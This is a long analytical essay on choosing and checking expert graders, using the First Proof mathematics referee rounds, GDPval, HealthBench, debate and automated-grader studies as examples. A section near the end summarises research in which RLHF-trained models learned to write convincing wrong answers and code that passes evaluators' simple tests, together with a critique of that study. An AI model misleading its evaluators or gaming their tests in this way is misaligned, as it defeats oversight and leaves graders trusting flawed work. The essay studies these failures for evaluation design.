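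Graders can make the same mistakes even if they learned from different textbooks, because some answers mislead almost everyone. Suppose 70% of the answers are easy, and every grader judges them correctly. The other 30% contain subtle flaws or valid but unfamiliar steps, and each grader independently has only a 20% chance of judging each one correctly. Each grader is then right 76% of the time, but two graders agree on about 90% of the answers, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 95%.

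Marquardt and Pemstein consider shared errors very hard to fix after researchers have collected the ratings. Ideally, researchers would choose experts who are unlikely to be biased or whose biases differ, but this is hard to do and to check.

A company hiring graders has reason to recruit people who trained in different places and to keep them from discussing answers before they grade. If graders with different habits still agree, a shared mistake is less likely to be the reason. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among the same number of graders from one law firm.

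### Asking graders what the others will say

If verdicts are the only data, graders in a correct minority look incompetent. But people who notice something others miss often know they are in the minority. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed asking people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer.

Suppose that in 1885, 100 mathematicians had judged Kempe's proof. Ninety accept it and predict that 3% of their colleagues will reject it. The other ten have found the flaw. They know how easy it is to miss, and they correctly predict that only 10% will reject the proof. The average prediction is

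0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 10% = 3.7%

In fact 10% reject it, so rejection is more popular than the group expected. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy call such an answer "surprisingly popular" in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) and recommend choosing it over the majority's answer.

Suppose everyone understands that 10% of mathematicians would reject a proof with a flaw like this and 1% would reject a sound one. Someone who thinks the proof has a 22% chance of being flawed should predict that about 3% will reject it, since 0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 1% ≈ 3%. Someone who is certain that it is flawed should predict 10%, and nobody should predict more. So if the proof is flawed, the average prediction will be too low unless everyone is certain of the flaw. For the same reason, if the proof is sound, more mathematicians will accept it than predicted.

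Prelec's truth serum also gives each person a score, so it can rank graders. The main part of the score is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the share of people who gave that person's answer divided by the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it. The rest rewards accurate predictions. If both parts have equal weight, the ten who rejected the proof would each score about 1.08 and the ninety who accepted it about −0.12, so the correct minority would rank higher.

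Prelec designed the score mainly to encourage honesty about things that nobody can check. He proved that, under certain conditions, people get the highest expected score by answering truthfully if everyone else does too. John, Loewenstein and Prelec tried it in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Some of the psychologists were told that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity, and they admitted to more of the practices than the others did. This suggests that the scoring can make people more candid, but candid graders can still be wrong.

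The 2017 paper tested accuracy with questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes and expected others to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered, so "no" was surprisingly popular. The researchers also asked dermatologists whether skin lesions were malignant, and asked art professionals and laypeople to estimate the prices of artworks. Over 490 questions, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21.3% fewer errors than choosing the majority's answer, a useful improvement that still left most of the errors.

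The method needs a group large enough to estimate percentages, and most exams have only a few graders for each answer. It also assumes that people agree on how often each verdict would occur if the answer were valid and if it were flawed. Suppose Kempe's proof had been correct, but ten of a hundred mathematicians had rejected it because of an eccentric theory. If the other ninety had never heard of the theory and expected 1% to reject the proof, rejection would again be surprisingly popular, but this time it would be wrong. The percentages alone may not distinguish cranks from experts. Asking those who reject a proof to explain the flaw would help, if someone can judge the explanation.

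### Is expert disagreement error or a difference in standards?

The methods so far assume that each answer has one correct verdict, or at least one true level of quality. If experts have different but reasonable standards, as the Thai examiners may have had, a model based on that assumption will rate those who use the less common one as incompetent. Recent studies have tried to find out why experts disagree.

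*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Three were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry. Lin and colleagues wanted to train an AI model to imitate each expert. They conclude that experts often disagree because they apply different but reasonable standards.

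Some of their evidence fits this view. Some experts were much harder to imitate than others, and for seven of the nine, adding the expert's own description of their criteria to basic background information made the model less accurate. Experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, but they may also not follow the criteria they describe, or the small AI model in the study may have been bad at using those criteria. On innovativeness, the model matched the experts' exact scores only about 4% of the time. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would do better, so the model was probably scoring systematically too high or too low, and its low accuracy is weak evidence of how subjective innovativeness is.

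Lin and colleagues also had experts rescore some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. The researchers suggest that experts' standards may change as they gain experience, but it is at least as plausible that many of the scores were partly noise. The paper doesn't give the number of repeat scores. All three percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight.

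Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, attribute more of the disagreement to unclear texts and instructions. They took yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning. For each study, the three researchers and 13 AI models independently classified the same 100 texts with the same instructions. On average, pairs of researchers agreed on 99% of the texts when classifying negative campaigning but only 53% when classifying emotive rhetoric.

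They then asked five specialists with doctorates to classify texts from two of the studies, two specialists for one study and three for the other. Each specialist judged 20 texts, ten on which the AI models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time when the models had agreed most and 60% when they had agreed least. The drop is large, though the sample is small, and 60% agreement on a yes-or-no question may be little better than chance.

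The three researchers showed the same drop, from 93% to 60%. Crowd workers, however, agreed with one another 60% of the time on texts that were easy for the models and 66% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. One would expect this if crowd workers often make careless mistakes, which can happen on any text, while careful readers disagree mainly about difficult texts. It suggests that the researchers' disagreements weren't mostly due to inattention.

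Careful readers may disagree about a text because it allows two reasonable readings, or because the one correct reading is as hard to find as the flaw in Kempe's proof. Either could explain the drop from 93% to 60%.

Nakamura and colleagues have more direct evidence that instructions matter. In one task, they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then classified the same texts again. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the newer AI models also agreed more with the researchers, but two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

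The clearer rule helped so much that the disagreement probably wasn't due to a lack of ability. However, the researchers wrote the new rules themselves and had seen the texts before, so other readers might improve less. A rule to mark every unclear text "no" would also produce plenty of agreement, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear cases into a category this way can make the results less valid.

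Agreement also depends on which quality the experts are judging. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across 21 questions. They tended to agree about features visible in the text, such as practical advice or questions that explored the other person's experience, but agreed much less about whether a response communicated an understanding of that experience.

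Kumar and colleagues point out that graders asked about intentions have to guess, because a transcript doesn't show them. This is a third possible reason for disagreement, besides error and different standards, since experts may want the same thing but lack the information to judge it. A company could get more agreement by asking only about visible features, such as how many questions a supporter asks or how many cases a lawyer cites. But a supporter can ask many questions without understanding anything, and a lawyer can cite many cases without making an argument.

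### Comparing graders with themselves

One way to separate noise from settled differences is to compare how often graders agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves. Suppose two graders judge 100 answers and later judge them again without remembering their verdicts. Each has a settled verdict on every answer but accidentally gives the opposite one 10% of the time. Each will then give the same verdict twice on

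0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the answers. If the two graders have the same settled verdicts, they will also agree with each other 82% of the time. If they agree with each other only 60% of the time, slips can't be the whole explanation. Let d be the share of answers on which their settled verdicts differ. They will agree on 82% of the answers where the settled verdicts match and on 18% of the others, when exactly one of them slips:

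0.82 × (1 − d) + 0.18 × d = 0.60

This gives d ≈ 0.34, so the graders would still disagree about roughly a third of the answers if neither ever slipped.

A company can use the calculation to estimate how much disagreement it could remove by giving graders more time or averaging repeated verdicts. The calculation assumes that slips are equally common on all answers, and it doesn't identify the cause of the settled differences. One grader may have a stricter standard or a longstanding misunderstanding of the law. To find out, someone has to show each grader the other's reasons, much as the researchers did with the calculus proof. If neither grader changes their mind, the company may have to decide which standard it wants.

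## How were graders chosen when experts judged AI work, and how far did they agree?

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has published unusually full records of how it chose experts to judge AI work and what it did when they disagreed. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published, so an AI system can't look up the proofs. The organisers ran the project three times in 2026 and handled the grading differently each time.

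### A message board instead of referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round, held in February, as an informal experiment. The organisers released ten problems, let anyone work on them with any AI system for a week, and then published the human solutions, but didn't grade anything. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, mathematicians could discuss the AI systems' proofs on a message board, but the organisers soon found that some proofs were nearly impossible to check.

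Developers were therefore free to announce their own results. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes two counts from OpenAI. In one statement, the company said it believed at least five of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. In another, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the count as at least six, with problem 2 as the extra one. OpenAI based both counts on "feedback from experts", but in the quoted statements it didn't identify the experts or say how many read each proof. Other mathematicians had already found possible holes in at least one of the six.

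The organisers had also tried two public models, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. These confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but experts judged only two correct. Scientific American describes the companies' internal efforts in February as opaque and far more successful than their public models. Better models may explain most of that difference. But human mathematicians had worked with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had gathered its own expert feedback, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to human help or lenient grading.

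### Referees chosen by nomination

For the second round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. Nature called this round the first test of AI to combine research-level problems, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. A harness is software that calls an AI model many times, for example to attempt a proof and then check it. A technical fault kept one harness from answering one of the ten problems, which left 39 solutions to grade.

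The people who contributed each problem suggested mathematicians who knew the field well enough to grade it. After several rounds of invitations, three had accepted for each problem, or 30 in all. Abouzaid and colleagues describe no test of how well these mathematicians referee. They relied on the contributors' opinions of their colleagues, and peer ratings of this kind predicted accuracy poorly in Burgman and colleagues' workshops. But those workshops compared people who were all qualified to take part. The contributors had to find the few people who could follow a proof about, say, von Neumann algebras, and they were likely to know who could.

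The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They saw each solution under a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written it. Each solution went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. The referees knew they were reading AI output, since one refers to "another, similar, AI solution". Some also compared the submissions with the human solution, which makes a missing idea easier to notice but could also make a referee suspicious of any proof that uses a different approach.

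There is some evidence that this didn't happen. One system solved a problem about random processes using a different method from the human proof, and it proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

### What the verdicts meant

Referees chose among four verdicts. "Essentially flawless" meant that any remaining disagreement was about style, and "minor revisions" meant a few errors that someone could readily correct. A solution needed "major revisions" if a flaw would take significant work to repair, and a referee was to reject it if its strategy wasn't clearly salvageable. The first two verdicts counted as a pass. The editors read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict:

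| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (harness) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot (harness) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (harness) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Some referees asked where the boundaries between categories were. For a solution with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge repairing it. If the referee was confident that nobody would need to check the repair, the solution needed minor revisions. Otherwise it needed major revisions.

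This rule gives referees a definite question, but to answer it they have to predict how hard a gap in a proof would be to fill, as well as assess what is missing. Two referees can agree on exactly what is missing and still disagree on how hard it would be to supply. A referee who has filled many similar gaps will be more confident, so the more experienced referee may be more lenient.

The editors also ruled that a comprehensible and correct solution must receive a verdict of minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations. One solution with correct arguments passed even though the referees agreed that it didn't meet publication standards. Another passed even though it adapted a published paper, in places line by line, without citing it. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a journal would probably have rejected that solution immediately if a person had submitted it. The "minor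 revisions" verdict therefore didn't distinguish sound proofs with poor citations from proofs with small mathematical errors.

### How often the referees agreed

The editors published a summary of the referees' views on each solution. For 22 of the 39 solutions, the editors reported that every referee who made a recommendation made the same one. For two, they reported a difference of opinion. For the other 15, they described the referees' comments without saying what each referee recommended. The referees were therefore unanimous on at least 22 solutions (56%) and at most 37 (95%). The referees' own reports are also public, so readers can work out the exact figure.

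Even the lower figure is well above chance. Suppose two referees had picked verdicts at random, in the same proportions as the editors' final decisions (5 essentially flawless, 12 minor revisions, 3 major revisions and 19 rejections). They would have agreed

(5² + 12² + 3² + 19²) / 39² ≈ 35%

of the time, and three referees would all have agreed only about 15% of the time.

The referees are known to have disagreed on two solutions, but both times they agreed on whether the solution should pass. On one solution to a problem in computability theory, one referee recommended minor revisions and the other considered it essentially flawless. On a solution about matroids, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The editors chose the harsher verdict both times.

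This agreement is less impressive if the referees influenced one another. They were in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions, but only for clarification, and the organisers told them to make their own judgements. The summaries suggest that they sometimes went beyond clarification. The referees "debated" the matroid solution, and those reading one of the geometry solutions decided that a wrong citation should not lower its category. Nobody recorded what each referee thought before talking to the others, so we can't tell from the reports how much of the agreement came from discussion.

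The referees' reasons are better evidence than their verdicts, because other mathematicians can check at least some of them without having to trust the referees. One solution quoted a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this. Another solution relied on a false lemma, and the reports give an explicit counterexample.

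The review of the matroid solution also suggests that the referees didn't accept claims just because they sounded right. The solution relied on a claim presented as a result from the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but they found that neither of the cited sources established it and that proving it would take substantial work.

But reasons can only confirm that a rejection was justified. For the 17 solutions that passed, the reports show only that the referees found no serious flaw, and they may have missed one. If each referee independently had a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw, two referees would both miss it 9% of the time, and three would all miss it about 3% of the time. Specialists often share blind spots, so the chance that all of them miss a flaw is probably higher. One rejected solution cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only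 almost everywhere. All three referees rejected it, but the editors warn in their summary that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

The third round, in October 2026, dealt with some of these issues. According to First Proof (2026), thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five systems on ten new problems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes the reviewing as double blind, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (whether a solution credits the work it relies on).

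The separate scores measured quite different things. ProofCouncil, the most successful system, solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition, and only seven had adequate citations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and had adequate citations in four solutions. Reviewers could now criticize the writing without affecting the score for correctness, which removes one reason for experts to disagree.

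The new scale for correctness ran from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for mathematics, explains that an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or openly partial one received zero. In June, the referees had rejected both the solution that invented a theorem and one that made real progress but admitted it was incomplete. The new scale separates the two and discourages systems from wasting reviewers' time with incorrect solutions. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems.

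In *From Solvers to Research*, two or three referees scored each submission, which counted as correct if their average was at least 0.5. One referee can therefore easily block a proof. If two referees give it 1 and a third gives it −1, the average is about 0.33 and the proof fails. That is sensible for mathematics, where one real flaw is enough to invalidate a proof, but it also fails a good proof if the third referee is mistaken. An average can also completely hide a disagreement, since scores of 1 and −1 average to zero, the same score as a blank page.

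Changes in the grading also make it harder to measure progress. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. (Nine of the survey's authors had helped to build or lead the UCLA system that the referees graded in June, a conflict of interest that the survey discloses.) First Proof nevertheless compares the rounds and says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than before. The June report lists six passing solutions for ProofCouncil, so the improvement is three unless the earlier total includes the problem that it couldn't answer because of the technical fault. The organisers said in June that ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved that problem, but no referee graded an answer.

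Once the problems and solutions are public, other developers can use them, but without the referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested a system called Ansatz on the third batch and had a second AI model compare Ansatz's results with the published answers. The paper says that this grading checks only the statements, not the proofs, so an invalid proof of the right statement could pass.

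### Graders chosen by experience

First Proof needed 30 graders from one discipline. OpenAI's *GDPval* covers 44 occupations, from lawyers to nurses, and no small group of colleagues could have nominated people in all of them, so OpenAI looked for experience instead. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years in their occupation, and averaged 14 years of experience. They also needed a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibilities, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI then recruited additional experts from the same occupations to grade the work.

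Each grader received the original request, any reference files, and unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Graders had to justify their choices in detail, and a comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, OpenAI had each AI model attempt each of 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

Graders saw the work without labels, but an attentive grader might still have guessed who wrote it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A grader who disliked AI writing could then have marked it down, and one with a favourite model could have scored it higher. The graders didn't favour the sponsor, OpenAI, since they ranked Claude Opus 4.1, made by its competitor Anthropic, highest of the seven models tested. They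 judged Claude's work as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

The 71% agreement among the human graders and the automated grader's 66% agreement with them look close, but agreement understates the difference in accuracy. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair is really better, that there are no ties, and that all human graders are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. If p is their accuracy, then

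p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

which gives p ≈ 0.82. An automated grader with accuracy q would agree with one of these people on 0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) of the pairs. Setting this to 0.66 gives q ≈ 0.75. So a difference of five percentage points in agreement would correspond to about seven in accuracy.

The real difference could be larger, because OpenAI trained the automated grader to judge in the style of the experts, and some of its agreement with them may come from copying their mistakes. The difference could also be smaller if the experts share mistakes that the automated grader doesn't make. The calculation treats the experts' disagreements as errors, although the experts also considered style, format and aesthetics, on which people can reasonably differ.

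*GDPval* reports win rates over many comparisons, so nobody had to settle individual disputes. On the same assumptions, a majority of three graders would be right just over 90% of the time. Averaging their votes doesn't give the same benefit. It reduces the effect of luck, but mistakes still pull every win rate towards 50%. If a model's work were really better than the human's on 20% of tasks, graders who are right 82% of the time would prefer it on

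0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18 ≈ 31%

of them. Noisy graders therefore make a weak model look closer to human professionals than it is. The distortion is probably smaller in practice, because graders make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is clearly worse, and it hardly matters for a model that is already near 50%.

For *HealthBench* (2025), a benchmark of conversations about health, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for what a good response to each conversation should contain, and an AI model judged whether responses met each criterion. OpenAI compared a sample of these judgements with physicians' own and found that the model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

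As with other detailed rubrics, the people who write the criteria make much of the difficult judgement. It is also easier for the model to match the physicians when the physicians disagree more with each other. If they had agreed only as often as chance would predict, a model that guessed could have matched them.

### Graders who know the question best

Another option is to ask people who have already worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions whose human answers were still unpublished, and had the original authors judge the agents' two papers, both of which they rejected.

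Researchers who have spent months on a question are probably the best-informed graders of answers to it. They know which approaches fail and which results are too good to be true. An outside reviewer who has an afternoon to read the paper might not think of the control experiment that the author learned to include after a month of misleading results.

The same months of work can bias the author. Someone who chose one method over another has already decided that the other is worse, and may count a difference of approach as an error. If the AI's paper contradicts the author's, the author has a reason to hope the AI's is wrong. Blinding doesn't help much, because an author who receives a paper on an unpublished question from the organisers of an AI experiment can guess where it came from. There were also only two papers, and both were rejected, so one can't tell whether the same authors would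 have accepted a good one. The journal experiments with planted errors had the same weakness.

First Proof apparently had a grader of this kind as well. Richard Schwartz contributed a variation on a theorem about Möbius bands that he had proved in an earlier paper. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his proof. One of them cited two older papers but not Schwartz's, and a reviewer wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. Abouzaid and colleagues don't name the reviewer but say that the review reveals who it was. If it was Schwartz, he both set the problem and graded work adapted from his own proof.

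A referee can easily recognise work borrowed from their own paper, and several solutions even kept the labels T, B, D and H from Schwartz's paper. But such a referee also has a personal interest in being cited. The editors' rule about correct solutions limited the harm this could do, because a referee could not fail a correct proof for missing citations. The solution that didn't cite Schwartz's paper passed with minor revisions.

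As another safeguard, the organisers asked every contributor before the tests to write down what was new in the human proof, how it worked and how difficult the problem was. Schwartz wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Statements like this make it harder for a contributor to decide, after an AI solves a problem, that it was easy all along.

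A contributor's view of the problem can also be incomplete. The two mathematicians who set the computability theory problem said it took them several days to find their example. One referee pointed out that an expert who knew certain earlier papers well enough could have solved it in a few hours, and three referees criticised one of the AI solutions for not citing that literature. These referees came from outside the original project and brought knowledge that the contributors either didn't have or hadn't thought relevant.

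### Nomination, experience and authorship

These three ways of choosing graders suit different situations. Using authors as graders works only for questions that someone has already answered. It also provides very few graders for each question, and co-authors have usually discussed their opinions with each other before they see the AI's answer. A project that uses authors can learn a lot from their objections, but someone else should decide whether those objections are fatal.

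Nomination can reach specialists whom no recruiter would find, and it works best in small fields where people know each other's work. But contributors are likely to nominate people who share their methods and standards, which makes agreement among those graders less informative. Someone outside the contributor's circle could choose one of the three graders, which would help but would make it harder to find people who can follow the proof.

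Experience is the easiest of the three for an outsider to verify, which matters when a project needs thousands of comparisons in dozens of occupations. It is also the least specific, because someone with four years as a lawyer may not have worked on the kind of contract they are grading. The evidence from exam marking also gives little reason to expect someone with fifteen years of experience to grade better than someone with five.

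None of these projects appears to have measured how well its graders could tell valid answers from answers with known flaws. First Proof published reasons that others can check, and OpenAI measured agreement between graders.

First Proof came closest to such a test, by accident. The team behind Momus reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run, and the referees, who didn't know which system had produced each solution, rejected nine of Momus's ten. But this was an easy test, because several solutions included statements that they were partial and the faults had left visible disclaimers in some of the output.

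The organisers had better material in the human solutions. Before the second round, an independent expert had checked each one, and none had been published. An editor could have rewritten a few in the style of an AI system, removed a necessary step from half of those, and given them all animal names like the rest. The referees would have had to grade these before seeing the human solutions, and each extra proof would have taken time from grading the real ones.

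## Can non-experts or AI models grade answers they could not have written?

First Proof's referees and GDPval's graders came from the same fields as the answers they judged. Such people are scarce, and a project that can't find enough of them has to rely on graders who couldn't have written the answers. The argument for this is that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, for example, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. A proof with every step written out can also be easier to check than to come up with. Few schoolchildren would think of the two-case proof about multiples of 3, but many could check its algebra.

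Checking is harder when an answer leaves something out. To notice that the proof is missing one of its two cases, a reader has to work out what a complete proof would need, which is a large part of writing one. False citations are hard to catch for a similar reason. Anyone can confirm that a paper exists, but someone who can't understand it may not notice that it lacks the theorem a First Proof solution attributed to it. Professional answers also depend on knowledge that nobody writes down. A treatment plan can contain only true statements and still be dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys, and a grader who doesn't know to ask about kidneys will miss the danger.

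### Do debates and AI advice help non-experts?

Confirming a gap in an answer is easier than finding it. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate that uses this difference. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Exposing the other's mistakes helps each model win, so the judge only has to assess objections, not come up with them.

Early experiments on debate had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. But another 2024 study found that without this advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debaters who could read the hidden text could give the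 judge information from it, so those gains may be weak evidence of how well debate works when the judge has all the text but lacks the expertise to assess it.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people without relevant expertise. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

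The gain from debate is weak evidence that debate helps. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, so its 57.6% accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points and isn't clearly better than guessing. The group also started below 50%, because the researchers had made sure that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. A debate that merely confused everyone would therefore have raised the group's accuracy towards 50%. Another group rose from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, which confusion can't explain, but that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

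With these two groups pooled, 61.3% of judgements were right after the debate. Among judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. Debate therefore probably helps non-experts somewhat, but graders who get about a quarter of their most confident judgements wrong still need supervision. Combining several people's judgements in a confidence-weighted vote gave 65.3% accuracy, while letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

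Evaluators might also do well by trusting the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was more accurate overall than a typical human rater. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which evaluators knew that a model was usually but not always right. None of the simple forms of assistance tested had an overall advantage, though in one study arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from more optimistic research and concluded that the evaluators had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

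A grader's overall accuracy can also hide a decline in the ability to catch mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions with known answers. Unassisted committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. In one form of assistance, Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers with short reasons. The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions Sonnet had answered wrongly fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

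Shi and colleagues hid Sonnet's ranking and showed the candidate answers in random order, so people weren't just deferring to its first choice. On one set of questions, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time, whereas a random choice would have been right at least a third of the time. People were apparently drawn to the same wrong answers that Sonnet ranked highly.

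These results may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers deliberately selected tasks that AI models found difficult. They also did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect. But a second form of assistance, in which Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in most of the answers, produced a similar drop. Assisted people were also worse at recognising unsafe plans and better at recognising safe ones, so the help may have made them more lenient.

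AI advice can also make graders agree without making them more accurate. In a small study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. A company that shows all its graders the same critique could ask them to record a verdict first.

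### Wrong answers that persuade

Developers often train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of or that another model predicts they would approve of. If people approve of some wrong answers, RLHF could teach a model to be convincing instead of correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to choose the right one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and could read the model's choice and argument. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but made its wrong answers more convincing. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before and 65.1% after. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%,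 above the 50% expected from random guessing.

In a programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after the model was trained. The training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write simple tests. The trained model wrote partly wrong programs that still passed the evaluators' tests, and its code was harder to read.

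In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued that much of the effect came from an unrealistic setup. In the passage task, the model that assigned rewards was never given the passage, and the model in training was given so little of it that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they repeated only one of the three training setups and did not rerun the experiment with people. According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

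The criticism matters a great deal for estimating how often ordinary training produces misleading models, but less for choosing graders, because real people accepted the persuasive wrong answers, however the model had learned to write them. But these people were in a hurry, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The experiment therefore can't show how well a careful grader with enough time would resist such arguments. It does suggest that a grader who passed a test on clumsy wrong answers should take another when the models become more persuasive.

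### Can a model grade a question it can't answer?

AI models read quickly, so time is less of a problem for them, but they may lack the necessary knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) compared automated graders' and experts' judgments of whether AI answers to finance and other questions were correct. Without a correct reference answer, the graders agreed closely with the experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves. Giving the graders answers written by experts largely solved this problem.

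One explanation is that a model without a reference answer has to rely on what it would have answered. If its own answer would be wrong, it will tend to accept answers with the same mistake and reject correct ones. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) scored graders by averaging the share of correct answers they accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected, so guessing would score 0.5. An automated grader scored 0.645 with neither the relevant knowledge nor a reference, 0.852 with the knowledge, and 0.919 with a reference. Some of the gain from the reference was automatic, because correct answers in this test repeated it. A reference could do harm where many different answers were acceptable. It led a grader to mark more correct sentences in summaries as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

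A reference answer can also help people grade. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors graded AI answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They agreed with each other closely (kappa 0.88), and the paper says that people without special legal expertise could grade reliably in this way. An automated grader was stricter, rejecting 15% of the answers that the human graders accepted but accepting only 3% of those they rejected. As with detailed rubrics, though, whoever wrote the official answers had already done most of the difficult work.

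Automated graders don't always follow the reference either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with altered ones and found that automated graders often relied on their own knowledge instead. That would help if a reference contained a mistake, but it also means an examiner can't assume that a model is applying the exam's standard just because it was instructed to.

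Mathematical proofs are a harder test for automated graders. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They planted errors that should cost a certain number of points under the marking scheme, and produced 48 solutions for experts and AI models to grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

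weighted kappa = 1 − Σ w O / Σ w E

Here O is how often a pair of scores occurred, E is how often it would occur by chance, and w is the squared difference between the two scores divided by 49. A four-point disagreement therefore counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

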